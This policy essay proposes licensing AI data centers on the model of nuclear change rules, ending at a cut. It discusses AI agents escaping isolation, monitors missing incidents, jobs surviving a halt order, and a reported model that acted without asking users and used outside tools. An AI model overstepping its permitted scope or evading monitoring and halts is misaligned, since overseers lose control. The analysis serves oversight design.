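Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a similar rule. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By September 2025 the company was relying more on judgement, and planned a new risk assessment if a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now organizes much of it around periodic risk reports.

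The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was broader. It covered new frontier models, including some used only internally, and smaller updates that turned out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if those changes meant the earlier safety reports no longer applied.

Numerical triggers are easier for an outsider to check, but they can miss a change that uses little compute yet makes a model much more dangerous. A trigger like "materially better" could catch that change, but only if the developer already knows roughly what the model can do. The old numerical rules avoided this problem, because a developer knows how much compute it has used before it runs any tests. A regulator would probably want both kinds of trigger.

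These are company policies, so a developer can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. They also cover models and the conditions in which people use them. None of the triggers above depends on replacing accelerators or rewiring a cluster.

### Executive Order 14110 and the definition of a cluster

For a little over a year, the US did have a reporting trigger for hardware. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. A company would have to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the department set its own definition, the order covered machines that met three conditions:

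- They were all in a single data center.
- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through one another.
- Together they had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

The 100,000 accelerators in the example cluster have a combined rated speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, exactly at the threshold. Their lower speed in practice wouldn't matter, because the order used the theoretical maximum. A regulator can therefore calculate the figure from a list of the equipment, without knowing how well the developer's software runs.

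The owner of a cluster of 60,000 of these accelerators, with a combined speed of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, could have crossed the line in several ways. Adding 40,000 more would have brought the total to 10²⁰, and replacing the existing ones with chips twice as fast would have brought it to 1.2 × 10²⁰. The owner could also have crossed it by installing a faster link to a second hall of the same size in the same data center.

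The definition of a cluster had a gap, because two data centers a few miles apart wouldn't count as one cluster no matter how fast the link between them was. The network threshold of 100 gigabits per second was also low, since AI clusters were already using links several times faster. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed raising it to 300. Under the proposal, companies would have reported every quarter, including clusters they planned to acquire and large training runs they planned to start in the next six months.

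The proposed rule would have given the government notice before a company built or expanded a large cluster, but no power to refuse. The department hadn't finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The definition therefore has no legal force now, but it's a useful precedent because it combined chip count, chip speed and network speed in one threshold.

### Export licenses

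Export control is the one area of US law where some companies need approval before putting accelerators in a data center. An exporter needs a license from the Commerce Department to ship the most advanced chips to certain countries. The license covers particular items, quantities, recipients and uses. The exporter generally has to apply again to send many more chips than the license allows or to supply a different customer. Moving the chips to a new user within the same foreign country can also require approval.

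In 2024 the department created an alternative for data centers abroad. An operator can apply to become a "validated end user", and the government reviews the site's security and customers, among other things. Suppliers can then ship approved items to the site without a separate license for each shipment. This somewhat resembles a facility license, since the government first approves the site and the operator must then keep to the conditions. The department has changed its chip rules several times since, so the requirements depend heavily on the country and the date.

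Export controls show that a government can require approval for individual shipments of accelerators, at least when they cross a border. But their purpose is to keep the chips from certain users and uses. An American company that replaces every chip in a Texas data center isn't exporting anything, so it doesn't need an export license, however much faster the new cluster is.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

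Medical software rules come closer to what a compute license might need. A company must normally get the Food and Drug Administration's authorization before selling an AI tool for reading medical scans. For many devices, it needs a new clearance if a later change "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. A developer that retrained its software every few months might have to go back to the agency each time.

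In 2022 Congress gave such companies another option, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its application and gets them approved together with the device. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Under the guidance for AI software that the FDA finalized in December 2024, the process goes roughly like this:

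1. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make. Here it wants to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals and make it work with a second brand of scanner. The changes must keep the software within its intended use, so it can't add a plan to look for tumors.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and send the update to hospitals. The protocol also sets the score that the new version has to reach.
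3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect one another, and what would happen if it made all of them.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application. If the agency authorizes the device, the plan becomes part of the authorization.
5. When the company later makes a listed change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company records the results and releases it without another application. If the version fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

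The test has to be precise enough that the company can't argue with the result. Suppose the company will run each new version on 400 scans that show a stroke. If the software finds a proportion *p* of them, a common estimate of the lowest plausible value for its true success rate is

*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/400).

The protocol requires the lower figure to be at least 88%. A version that finds 368 of the 400 strokes scores 92%, with a lower figure of 89.3%, so it passes. A version that finds 360 scores 90%, but its lower figure is 87.1%, so the company can't release it.

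Every version must meet the same fixed limit, so a series of slightly worse versions can't take the software far below the standard the FDA approved. Ten "essentially the same" revisions could have caused that kind of drift in a calculated pressure at a reactor. The company also has to consider the combined effect of its planned changes at the start, whereas under 50.59 the owner can judge unrelated changes one by one. As a further safeguard, Congress required that a company seeking to show another device is equivalent to this one compare it only with the version the FDA cleared or approved, not with a version updated under the plan.

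The AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. But where the provider carries out that assessment itself, nobody outside the company has to agree that the planned changes are safe. The FDA's version is much stronger because the agency reads the plan before authorizing the device.

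The FDA's approach is also narrower than the NRC's proposed programs for calculation methods, which would let owners adopt methods the agency had never seen. The maker of the stroke software has to name the change and the passing score, and the FDA has to accept both. The drawback is that the plan covers only what the company could foresee. If researchers invent a much better kind of model two years later, the company will probably have to submit a new application to use it, because the protocol tests for the problems the company expected when it wrote the plan.

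## What would a compute license have to describe before a change could be judged against it?

The maker of the stroke software can judge each new version because the FDA accepted a passing score in writing beforehand. A reactor owner also has a written baseline, the safety analysis report, and all eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 refer to it. The owner needs the report's list of accidents to say whether a change creates a new type of accident, and its calculated doses to tell that 4.5 rem is an increase.

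A compute license would need a similar document, which we can call a facility safety report. It would be useful even without a change rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments may soon require preapproval of frontier training runs and audits of data centers. Auditors would also need a written description to check the building against.

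According to NEI, reactor owners evaluate a change at the level of detail in their safety analysis report, so a vague report catches fewer changes. At San Onofre, the report left out the original flow model, and one inspector concluded that a new model therefore couldn't count as a departure. Similarly, a data-center operator that wrote only "we monitor jobs appropriately" could later switch off half its monitors without contradicting its description. The regulator would have to prescribe the minimum contents of that description, because the operator gains by leaving things out.

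### The contents of a facility safety report

Suppose a cloud company runs the 100,000-accelerator cluster from the earlier examples and rents it to an AI developer. The report would start with the hazards, which take the place of a reactor's analysed accidents. Four seem essential:

- Someone steals the weights of a model.
- An AI system acts outside its permitted scope, for example by connecting to computers that it has no permission to use.
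- The developer trains a model with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing biological weapons, before anyone has safeguards ready for it.
- A tenant uses the cluster for something that the cloud company can't see and wouldn't allow.

Developers already see milder forms of the scope problem. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

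The report would then describe the functions that guard against these hazards, set a limit for each, and explain how the companies show they meet it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Function | Limit | Method of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | At most 10 gigabytes a day leave the cluster, all through one approved gateway | Measure the traffic and compare it with the size of the weights |
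| Network isolation | No other route leads from the training machines to the outside | Trace every connection, and have testers try to get out |
| Monitoring | Monitors check at least 99% of the actions AI systems take, and miss at most 2% of planted incidents | Plant harmless incidents and count the misses |
| Halting a job | Everything stops within 60 seconds of an order | Unannounced drills |
| Capability testing | The developer tests the model after every 10²⁵ FLOP and pauses if it scores above 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge | Run the agreed test with the agreed tools and number of attempts |

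The report also has to state the assumptions behind each limit. Suppose the model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them through the gateway. If staff check the gateway's records every week, they should notice the theft before more than 7% of the weights have been copied.

Suppose the developer trains a 50-gigabyte version of the model that does nearly the same work. A thief could copy it in five days, before the weekly check. The network hasn't changed and the cluster still meets its 10-gigabyte limit, but the limit no longer gives the protection that the regulator approved. An engineer would notice this only if the report included the analysis's assumption that the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes.

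Some of these limits belong in the license itself, like a reactor's technical specifications, so that changing them always requires an amendment. The ban on other routes out and the 60-second halt are good candidates. The schedule for checking the gateway's records could stay in the report, where the operator could tighten it without prior approval. If every figure were binding, the operator would need approval for almost every change, as owners with older reactor licenses did in 1961.

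### How much of this have developers already written?

The closest existing document to the description a compute license would need is a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for a developer to explain why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose unacceptable risk. That paper counts training and fine-tuning as development, so a safety case could cover a model that never leaves the company.

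A safety case could supply much of the reasoning in a facility safety report, but it might not give an engineer anything to compare a change with. For example, a safety case could reasonably claim that "our monitoring makes an escape very unlikely", but to judge a change, the engineer also needs to know which actions the monitors check and how many incidents they miss. The methods for writing and using safety cases are also unsettled. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but they also list open research questions about these methods.

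Developers have begun to write safety cases anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.) The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It thought they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Thezvi wasn't sure OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be a very large improvement.

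OpenAI came closer to describing a facility in November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it runs models in training inside restricted environments, uses virtual machines to separate them from the underlying computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It tests this containment by having its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. OpenAI also has a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction during research, and monitoring that automatically halts the work if a model reaches the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

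That covers isolation, halting and part of the testing method. It's less exact about monitoring. OpenAI says it monitors frontier models in "most" deployment settings and in all internal settings where the models use tools. A regulator would want a percentage and a definition of what the company is counting. The company also reviews all this itself, through an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

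Most other published documents describe models. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, mainly reports test results for that model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that developers' safety policies state when they will test for dangerous capabilities and when they would halt development. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover the whole company, so they are a better template for a document that somebody has to keep up to date, but they don't describe a building either.

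A frontier developer could probably write the parts on capability testing, monitoring and halting from material it already has. The description of the cluster would mostly be new, at least to a regulator. It would cover what equipment is there, how it connects, who can enter, and which safeguards depend on which machines. Some of this description would have to stay confidential, since a map of every route into the cluster would help a thief.

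### Who should hold the license?

A reactor license identifies the company responsible for the plant. Fermi America plans to build four reactors in Texas beside as much as 18 million square feet of AI infrastructure. The reactor license would go to one subsidiary, Fermi Nuclear LLC, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC draft review favors Fermi America's Texas AP1000 license* (2026). Fermi America has already filed part of the reactors' safety analysis report and plans to rent the AI space to large tenants, according to POWER's *NRC Accepts COLA for Fermi America's Behemoth Four-Unit AP1000 Nuclear Plant*. The subsidiary would be responsible for a change to a reactor pump, but responsibility for a change to a network switch in one of the AI halls would depend on the lease.

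Up to three parties at a rented cluster could hold the compute license. One is the building's owner, who controls the doors, power and cooling. The owner could stop a job by cutting the electricity, but it doesn't control the network and can't tell what is running, so it would make a poor licensee.

The developer knows most about the hazard, because it chooses the training method and tests the model. But it can't promise that nobody has added a cable in a building it doesn't run. It may also use several clusters, and it may leave when its lease ends while the equipment stays.

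The cloud company controls the equipment and can stop a job even if the tenant objects, but it can't test a model for dangerous capabilities.

A government doesn't have to put everything in one license. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that a government could license either the activity or the company, at development, deployment or both. *Certified Safe* (2024) suggests inspecting large new data centers and checking the identity of cloud customers. It also discusses chips with built-in security modules, which could let a regulator make permission to operate the chips depend on authorization for a particular training run.

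The cloud company should probably hold the facility license, because it can carry out most of the safety functions and is best placed to stop a job when the developer won't. The developer would need a separate authorization covering its training plans and capability tests, and the cloud company could run frontier jobs only for authorized developers. A developer with its own data center would hold both the license and the authorization.

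#### Two harmless changes that aren't harmless together

Separate licenses still leave a gap. Suppose the cloud company lets the manufacturer of its network switches connect remotely to diagnose faults. The connection reaches only the switches, so the company's engineers conclude that the training machines are as isolated as before.

In the same month, the developer starts a reinforcement learning run in which thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) practise writing and running programs. The programs run on ordinary servers next to the accelerators. The developer's engineers read in the facility safety report that the gateway is the only route out, and conclude that the agents can't reach the internet.

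The cloud company tested its halt command when all the work ran on accelerators, so the command doesn't stop the servers. Each company screened its own change and found nothing adverse, but together the changes have created a possible route out through the switches and allowed programs to keep running after someone orders a halt.

Reactors have a similar problem. NRC (2018) warned that digital upgrades need careful review if they involve networking, shared equipment or functions from different systems, because such upgrades can make safeguards less independent. But at a reactor, one owner can see both parts of the change.

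The facility safety report could deal with this by listing what each company assumes about the other. The developer's list would include "no remote connections", and the cloud company's would include "all work stops when the accelerators stop". A change that affects an assumption on either list would screen in, and the company proposing it would have to tell the other before making it. A developer that wanted to protect a trade secret could give the details to the regulator and tell the cloud company only which assumption the change affects.

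### The eight criteria for a compute facility

No regulator or company appears to have translated the criteria of 50.59 for data centers, so the middle column below is a first attempt.

| A reactor change needs approval if it would... | A compute change would need approval if it would... | Could an operator apply this today? |
|---|---|---|
| (i) cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an analysed accident | make weight theft, or another incident in the facility safety report, more than minimally more frequent | Only by judgement; there is no agreed number |
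| (ii) cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions | make a safeguard, such as monitoring or the halt command, more than minimally more likely to fail | Partly, using drills and planted incidents |
| (iii) cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analysed accident | more than minimally increase the harm from an incident in the report | Only with rough substitutes for harm |
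| (iv) cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction | more than minimally increase the harm that follows when a safeguard fails | Only with the same substitutes |
| (v) create the possibility of an accident of a different type | create the possibility of an incident that the report's analyses don't cover | Yes, if the report sorts incidents sensibly |
| (vi) create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | let a safeguard fail in a way the report doesn't cover, such as one fault disabling both monitoring and halting | Yes, for known connections between systems |
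| (vii) exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier | exceed or alter a limit on isolation, monitoring coverage or halting time | Yes, once the limits are in writing |
| (viii) depart from an approved method of evaluation | replace a capability test, or another method, with one that is easier to pass | Yes, though comparing two tests is difficult |

The criteria on consequences are hard to apply to a data center because the harms from a stolen model and a runaway agent have no common unit, whereas reactor engineers can measure consequences in rem. An operator could use the time it takes to halt the cluster as a substitute. If the limit is 60 seconds and the cluster now stops in 35, the reactor dose rule would let one change add up to a tenth of the remaining 25 seconds, or 2.5 seconds. This allowance is easy to calculate but may have little to do with harm. If an agent can do its damage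 in the first ten seconds, the difference between 35 and 37.5 seconds hardly matters.

### How large is a "minimal increase" when nobody knows the frequency?

NEI treats an increase of up to 10% in the frequency of an accident as minimal. Suppose 50 licensed facilities run for ten years, or 500 facility-years, and nobody detects a theft of weights. With no events in *n* years of operation, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/*n*. Thefts could therefore plausibly be happening at up to 0.006 per facility per year, or one per facility in about 170 years. That bound cannot show whether a new door lock has made theft 10% more likely.

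Detecting a 10% increase directly would take implausibly many thefts. If there were 840 in one period and 924 in the next, the increase would be 84. Random variation in the difference would be about √(840 + 924), or 42, so the increase would only just stand out.

Reactor owners have no such data on meltdowns either, so they estimate the risk from parts they can test, such as generators. A compute operator could do some of this for its safeguards. Suppose its monitors miss 20 of 1,000 planted incidents before a software change and 50 after it. The failure rate has more than doubled, so the change would need approval under NEI's factor-of-two test for malfunctions.

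The comparison with generators is imperfect, however, because generators don't time their failures to do the most harm. A thief looks for the weakest safeguard, and a capable AI system might too. Monitors that catch 98% of planted incidents could miss every attempt that uses a trick the testers never thought of. OpenAI's practice of having its strongest models try to break out should find some of those tricks, but next year's models may find ones that today's models miss.

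#### Judging software without a failure rate

When the nuclear industry began to install digital controls, engineers had no agreed way to calculate how likely the software was to malfunction. In 2002, NEI and the Electric Power Research Institute warned that this could make the criteria in 50.59 hard to apply to software. The institute's guideline on backup protection for digital systems concluded that qualitative estimates were good enough for that purpose.

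Under the NRC's 2018 supplement, the owner's engineers consider the design features that prevent or limit failures, the quality of the process that produced the software, and the software's record in similar use. They then decide whether the likelihood of failure is "sufficiently low". If it is, the change passes both likelihood criteria and both criteria on new events. The engineers must explain their reasoning well enough for an outsider to check it. NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) incorporated the NRC's advice on the rule.

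This approach could work for much of a compute facility. A gateway that passes only approved files is fairly simple, engineers can test it thoroughly, and similar devices have been in use for years. The approach works badly for a new frontier model, because the NRC lets owners rely on past experience only if the earlier equipment and its conditions of use were substantially similar, and developers build a new model to do things the last one couldn't.

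#### Assuming the worst, or setting a fixed target

Regulators can also work without accident frequencies by assuming that the accident happens. Under separate rules the NRC proposed for very small reactors, an applicant could analyze a worst-case accident and show that the dose at the site boundary would stay within 1 rem, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. As extra protection, the NRC would also limit each reactor to a total of 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

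A compute regulator could likewise ask whether the harm would be tolerable if a thief took every model in the building. A facility that trains only modest models might pass this test, and then it wouldn't need an estimate of how often theft would occur, or perhaps a license. A frontier facility would presumably fail, since the potential for intolerable harm is the reason to license it. So the test could help decide which facilities need a change rule, but it wouldn't help those facilities apply the rule.

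A fixed target seems better than a "minimal increase" limit for them. The Nuclear Energy Institute's manual for advanced reactors has owners set reliability targets for important equipment. A change that stops a component from meeting its target has to go through the full evaluation. The manual also limits the plant's total risk, so that a series of acceptable changes can't add up to an unacceptable one.

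Under the factor-of-two test, successive changes could raise the share of planted incidents that the monitors miss from 0.5% to 1%, then 2%, then 4%, and none would need approval. A fixed limit of 2% would require approval for the last change, but it would let an operator go from 0.5% to 2% in one step without asking. The NRC refused to let reactor owners use up their dose margin that way. A compute regulator that allowed it would have to choose a limit strict enough for every facility to operate at that level acceptably.

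### What counts as a different type of incident?

The criterion on new types of accident depends on how finely the report sorts incidents, though it doesn't need a precise number. If the report has a single category for "an AI system exceeds its permissions", almost nothing an agent does will count as a new type. If it lists every method of escape separately, each newly discovered software flaw will count as one, and the operator will have to apply for amendments frequently.

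Reactor practice takes a sensible middle course by classifying accidents according to the analysis they need. NEI doesn't count a break in a small pipe as a different type of accident if the analysis of a larger pipe in the same area already covers its effects. The test in the NRC's 2020 draft guide is whether the accident needs a different analysis. At a compute facility, an agent that escapes through a new software flaw would be the same type of accident as before if the report already assumes that an agent escapes and shows that the monitors would catch it in time.

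A case from July 2026 would probably count as different. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. If a safety report assumed that monitors could spot trouble by checking one action at a time, a harmful sequence of individually harmless actions would need a new analysis.

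But OpenAI learned this by using the model. An engineer who filled in the form beforehand could honestly have answered that no new type of failure was possible, as Edison's engineers could have at San Onofre. NEI also counts a new type of accident only if it is about as likely as those in the report. Because the frequencies are missing, an operator that dislikes the answer can call the new type improbable, and nobody will have the data to disagree. A compute rule should probably leave out the exception for improbable accidents until there is a record of failures to base it on.

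### Limits on isolation, and changes to capability tests

At a compute facility, isolation and monitoring serve the purpose of a reactor's barriers, so the criterion on barrier limits is easy to adapt. Suppose the cluster must halt within 60 seconds. A modification that raises the halting time from 35 seconds to 50 would not need approval under this criterion, though it may under another. Raising the limit to 90 seconds would need approval even if the cluster still stops in 35.

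Developers can currently change such limits on their own. OpenAI paused frontier training in September 2026 and restarted it on 1 October without internet access, giving its agents an offline store of web pages instead. It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Under a compute license, "no internet access" would be a limit, and OpenAI would have to show the regulator the new safeguards before restoring any access.

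Changes to capability tests are harder to judge. An engineer can compare two methods of calculating a containment's peak pressure because both give an answer in pounds per square inch. If a model scores 45% on an old test of dangerous knowledge and 35% on a new one, the new test may just be harder. A fairer comparison would run both tests on older models that the regulator already understands. The developer could adopt the new test without approval if that test flagged every model that the old one flagged.

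The agreed method also has to fix how hard the testers try. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in one attempt out of five. If testers allow ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they allow only one, it falls to 20%. The number of attempts is therefore part of the method, like the extra 5% of power in NEI's loss-of-coolant example, though a developer might regard it as just a setting because changing it leaves the questions and the model the same.

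A strict rule on methods could do harm if it stopped developers from replacing tests that no longer work. OpenAI needed new tests quickly in July. The rule should therefore let a developer add a test at any time, and should require approval only to drop or weaken one.

### Doesn't the hazard depend on what the cluster is running?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think the comparison with reactors fails, because a data center's hazard depends on the jobs it runs. The accidents possible at a reactor are determined by its amount of fuel, heat and pressure, which change little from one year to the next. The same accelerators can forecast the weather one day and start training a dangerous model the next, so a regulator would learn little about either job from a careful description of the building.

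OpenAI's own practice supports the objection, because the model and the task determined how much protection a job needed. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it requires its strictest security for work involving its Astra models, because they might have critical cyber capabilities. It requires the same security for all other cyber-related work. Many jobs stayed paused until the company could move them to environments that met the new standard.

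Section 50.59 also covers how an owner uses the plant, so an owner may need an evaluation to try experimental fuel even if the equipment stays the same. A facility safety report could set similar bounds on jobs. It might cover training runs of up to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with weights of at least 1,000 gigabytes and agents that have no internet access. The weather forecast would fall well within those bounds and need no evaluation. The developer's 50-gigabyte model would fall outside them, even though nobody had changed the cluster.

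Under NEI's manual for advanced reactors, a new experiment can skip a full 50.59 evaluation if it stays within the bounds of experiments already in the safety analysis report, or if the owner isolates the affected equipment from the rest of the plant. A data-center operator could use the same reasoning to approve most computing jobs in minutes.

The reply is weaker for frontier training. A reactor owner can measure the enrichment of new fuel before loading it, but a developer finds out what a model can do only by training and testing it. The license would therefore have to set bounds on things the developer knows beforehand, such as the planned compute and the tools it will give the agents. A run could stay within those bounds and still produce a model too capable for the safeguards, so the operator would have to be ready to stop it partway through.

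## Which hardware changes would need approval?

Suppose a licensed facility has two halls, each with 60,000 accelerators on its own network. Each accelerator is rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and training jobs achieve 40% of that. One hall therefore performs 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and takes about 48 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which California's law starts to cover a model. The halls are not currently linked, but if they worked together, they would reach that threshold in about 24 days.

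When the operator proposes a change, the result could be any of these:

- No review: staff log the work like any other repair.
- A record: engineers write an evaluation and keep it for inspectors.
- Notice: the operator tells the regulator beforehand but doesn't wait for an answer.
- Prior approval: the operator waits for the regulator's consent.

Section 50.59 has no advance-notice step. A reactor owner either applies for an amendment or makes the change and tells the NRC up to two years later. Under a compute license, advance notice would suit changes that are probably harmless but that a regulator might want to inspect while the work is going on.

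### Replacing accelerators

In a facility this large, chips stop working all the time. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated clusters in which each chip is interrupted once a year, a rate they call aggressive. At that rate, one of the facility's 120,000 chips would stop every four or five minutes. Most interruptions would probably need only a restart, but if one in twenty required a new chip, staff would replace about 16 chips a day.

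Replacing a failed chip with the same model is maintenance and needs no review, unless the spare differs slightly, for example by having newer firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip). Suppose the facility safety report relies on attestation, in which each chip produces a signed statement of the firmware it is running and the network rejects any version not on an approved list. Before adding the new firmware to the list, engineers should evaluate it and keep a record.

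Replacing all 120,000 chips with a new generation 2.5 times as fast is a bigger change. One hall would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days instead of 48, and the two halls together would take about 9.6 days instead of 24. Some of the safety functions depend on how fast the old chips were, so the operator can't screen the change out as an equivalent replacement, even though the new chips do the same job.

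Faster chips can leave too little time for capability testing. The developer has to test its model after every 10²⁵ FLOP. One hall performs that much computation in 4.8 days with the old chips and 1.9 days with the new ones. Suppose the developer needs three days to run the tests and study the results. It would have the results before the next test was due with the old chips, but not with the new ones.

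Monitoring has a similar problem. The monitors might be able to check 20% more actions than AI agents take on the old chips. If the agents then take 2.5 times as many actions on the new chips, the monitors can check only 48% of them, below the 99% that the facility safety report requires.

#### What a current chip would change

The specification for NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator, which is already on sale, lists several training speeds because the chip runs faster with less precise numbers. The last column below shows how long a hall of 60,000 Rubin chips would take to reach 10²⁶ FLOP if it still achieved 40% of each rated speed, which is probably optimistic for the less precise formats.

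| Number format | Rated speed of one Rubin chip | Time for one hall to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 12 days |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 2.8 days |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 1.4 days |

A license that limits FLOP/s without naming a number format is therefore ambiguous by almost a factor of nine. An operation on 4-bit numbers also does less useful work than one on 16-bit numbers, so the regulator can't just add the two counts together. It would be simpler to set a separate limit for each format that developers use for training.

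Counting chips would be worse. NVIDIA says 40,000 Rubin chips fit in a 100-megawatt data center, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts. If each hall in the example has a 90-megawatt supply, the operator could install only 36,000. The number of chips would fall by 40%, while the hall's rated speed at 16 bits would rise to 2.4 times its previous level.

Rubin usually comes as a rack that holds 72 accelerators along with new processors, switches and network cards, so an operator who buys it also changes the network. The rack's memory could also affect the halt command. Suppose each old server has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so a model with 1,000 gigabytes of weights needs at least two servers. The operator can stop the model by cutting the network between them. The new rack has about 20,700 gigabytes, enough for several copies of the model, and all of them could keep running after the operator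 disconnected the rack from the network.

The engineers also need to know whether any safeguard depends on the hardware they are removing. If the old network cards keep tenants apart, or the old firmware carries out the halt command, the swap replaces a safety system. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's simplified guidance on digital control upgrades isn't meant for replacing the system that shuts a reactor down in an emergency.

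Replacing every chip in the example should therefore need prior approval. A record would be enough if the regulator had already approved an analysis that assumed chips this fast, and if the new hardware performed the same security functions in the same way as the old. The operator could also install a single Rubin rack as a trial with only a record, if the rack stayed on the isolated network. The rack would add only about 0.24% to the facility's rated 16-bit speed.

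The engineers should use the specification of the chip they will receive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* put Rubin's memory bandwidth at 22 terabytes a second at launch, but NVIDIA's specification now lists 19.2. That difference is probably harmless, but a late change to a security feature might not be.

### Adding accelerators a few at a time

Now suppose the operator keeps the old chips and adds 4% more, or 4,800 accelerators. The time the two halls would need together falls from 24 days to 23, which looks minimal. But 25 successive additions of 4%, each of which looks unimportant on its own, would multiply the facility's original capacity by 1.04²⁵, or about 2.7, and cut the time to nine days. That is a larger increase in capacity than the new generation of chips gave.

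The NRC heard this objection before it adopted the present version of 50.59. In *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked the agency to justify its figure of 10% of the remaining margin and to explain how it would keep frequent small changes from wearing the margin away. Some members thought the limits in the Standard Review Plan gave enough protection. One member, Graham Wallis, pointed out that repeated 10% reductions effectively bring the margin to zero. He suggested that the NRC say openly that the rule allowed an "incremental approach to acceptance values at a manageable rate". He thought this might be the right policy, but that it was different from minimal change.

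A compute rule could measure growth in at least three ways. In the table, the ceiling is 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 25% above the facility's original rated speed of 1.2 × 10²⁰.

| What the operator compares each addition with | First addition that needs approval | Approvals over 25 additions |
|---|---|---|
| The facility just before the addition, with 10% allowed (a reset baseline) | None | 0 |
| The facility as last approved, with 10% allowed (a cumulative count) | The third | 8 |
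| A fixed ceiling | The sixth | 4, if the regulator sets each new ceiling 25% higher |

Section 50.59 uses something close to a reset baseline, even at research reactors whose owners don't have to submit updated safety reports, as the NRC explained in the Federal Register (1999). A reset baseline makes sense for checking whether a new part will work with the rest of the plant. But it controls size poorly, because an operator that grows slowly can keep growing indefinitely without approval.

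The cumulative count fixes this, but the 10% threshold is arbitrary. It would require approval for the third addition whether a facility's monitors could handle twice the load or were already unable to keep up.

A fixed ceiling is better if the regulator bases it on what the safeguards can handle. A reactor's technical specifications set this kind of ceiling on its power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept this limit even when it let owners with precise instruments leave less room for measurement error in their emergency cooling analysis. Owners could use the better instruments to justify a higher power level, but they still had to apply for a license amendment.

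Since a ceiling lets an operator add all the permitted capacity at once, the regulator could also require notice whenever capacity rises more than 10% above the last figure it received. In a series of 4% additions, the first would then normally need only a record, the third would need notice, and the sixth would need approval. These requirements could change depending on how much room is left under the ceiling, or if the operator puts the new machines outside the existing monitoring.

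Wallis also argued that margins exist because engineers are uncertain, so it makes sense to reduce them once the uncertainty has fallen. By that reasoning, a regulator would have reason to raise the ceiling and allow a larger facility after a year of good results from planted incidents and halt drills, but not just because the operator wants more chips.

Operators usually plan expansions in advance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reported in October 2025 that xAI planned to expand its 350-megawatt Colossus data center in Memphis to 1.5 gigawatts, and that OpenAI's 240-megawatt site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts. The sites would grow to roughly four and five times their capacity, respectively. Companies often plan a large campus in stages, so a regulator could ask for the whole plan at the start and judge it as one project.

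### Connecting the halls

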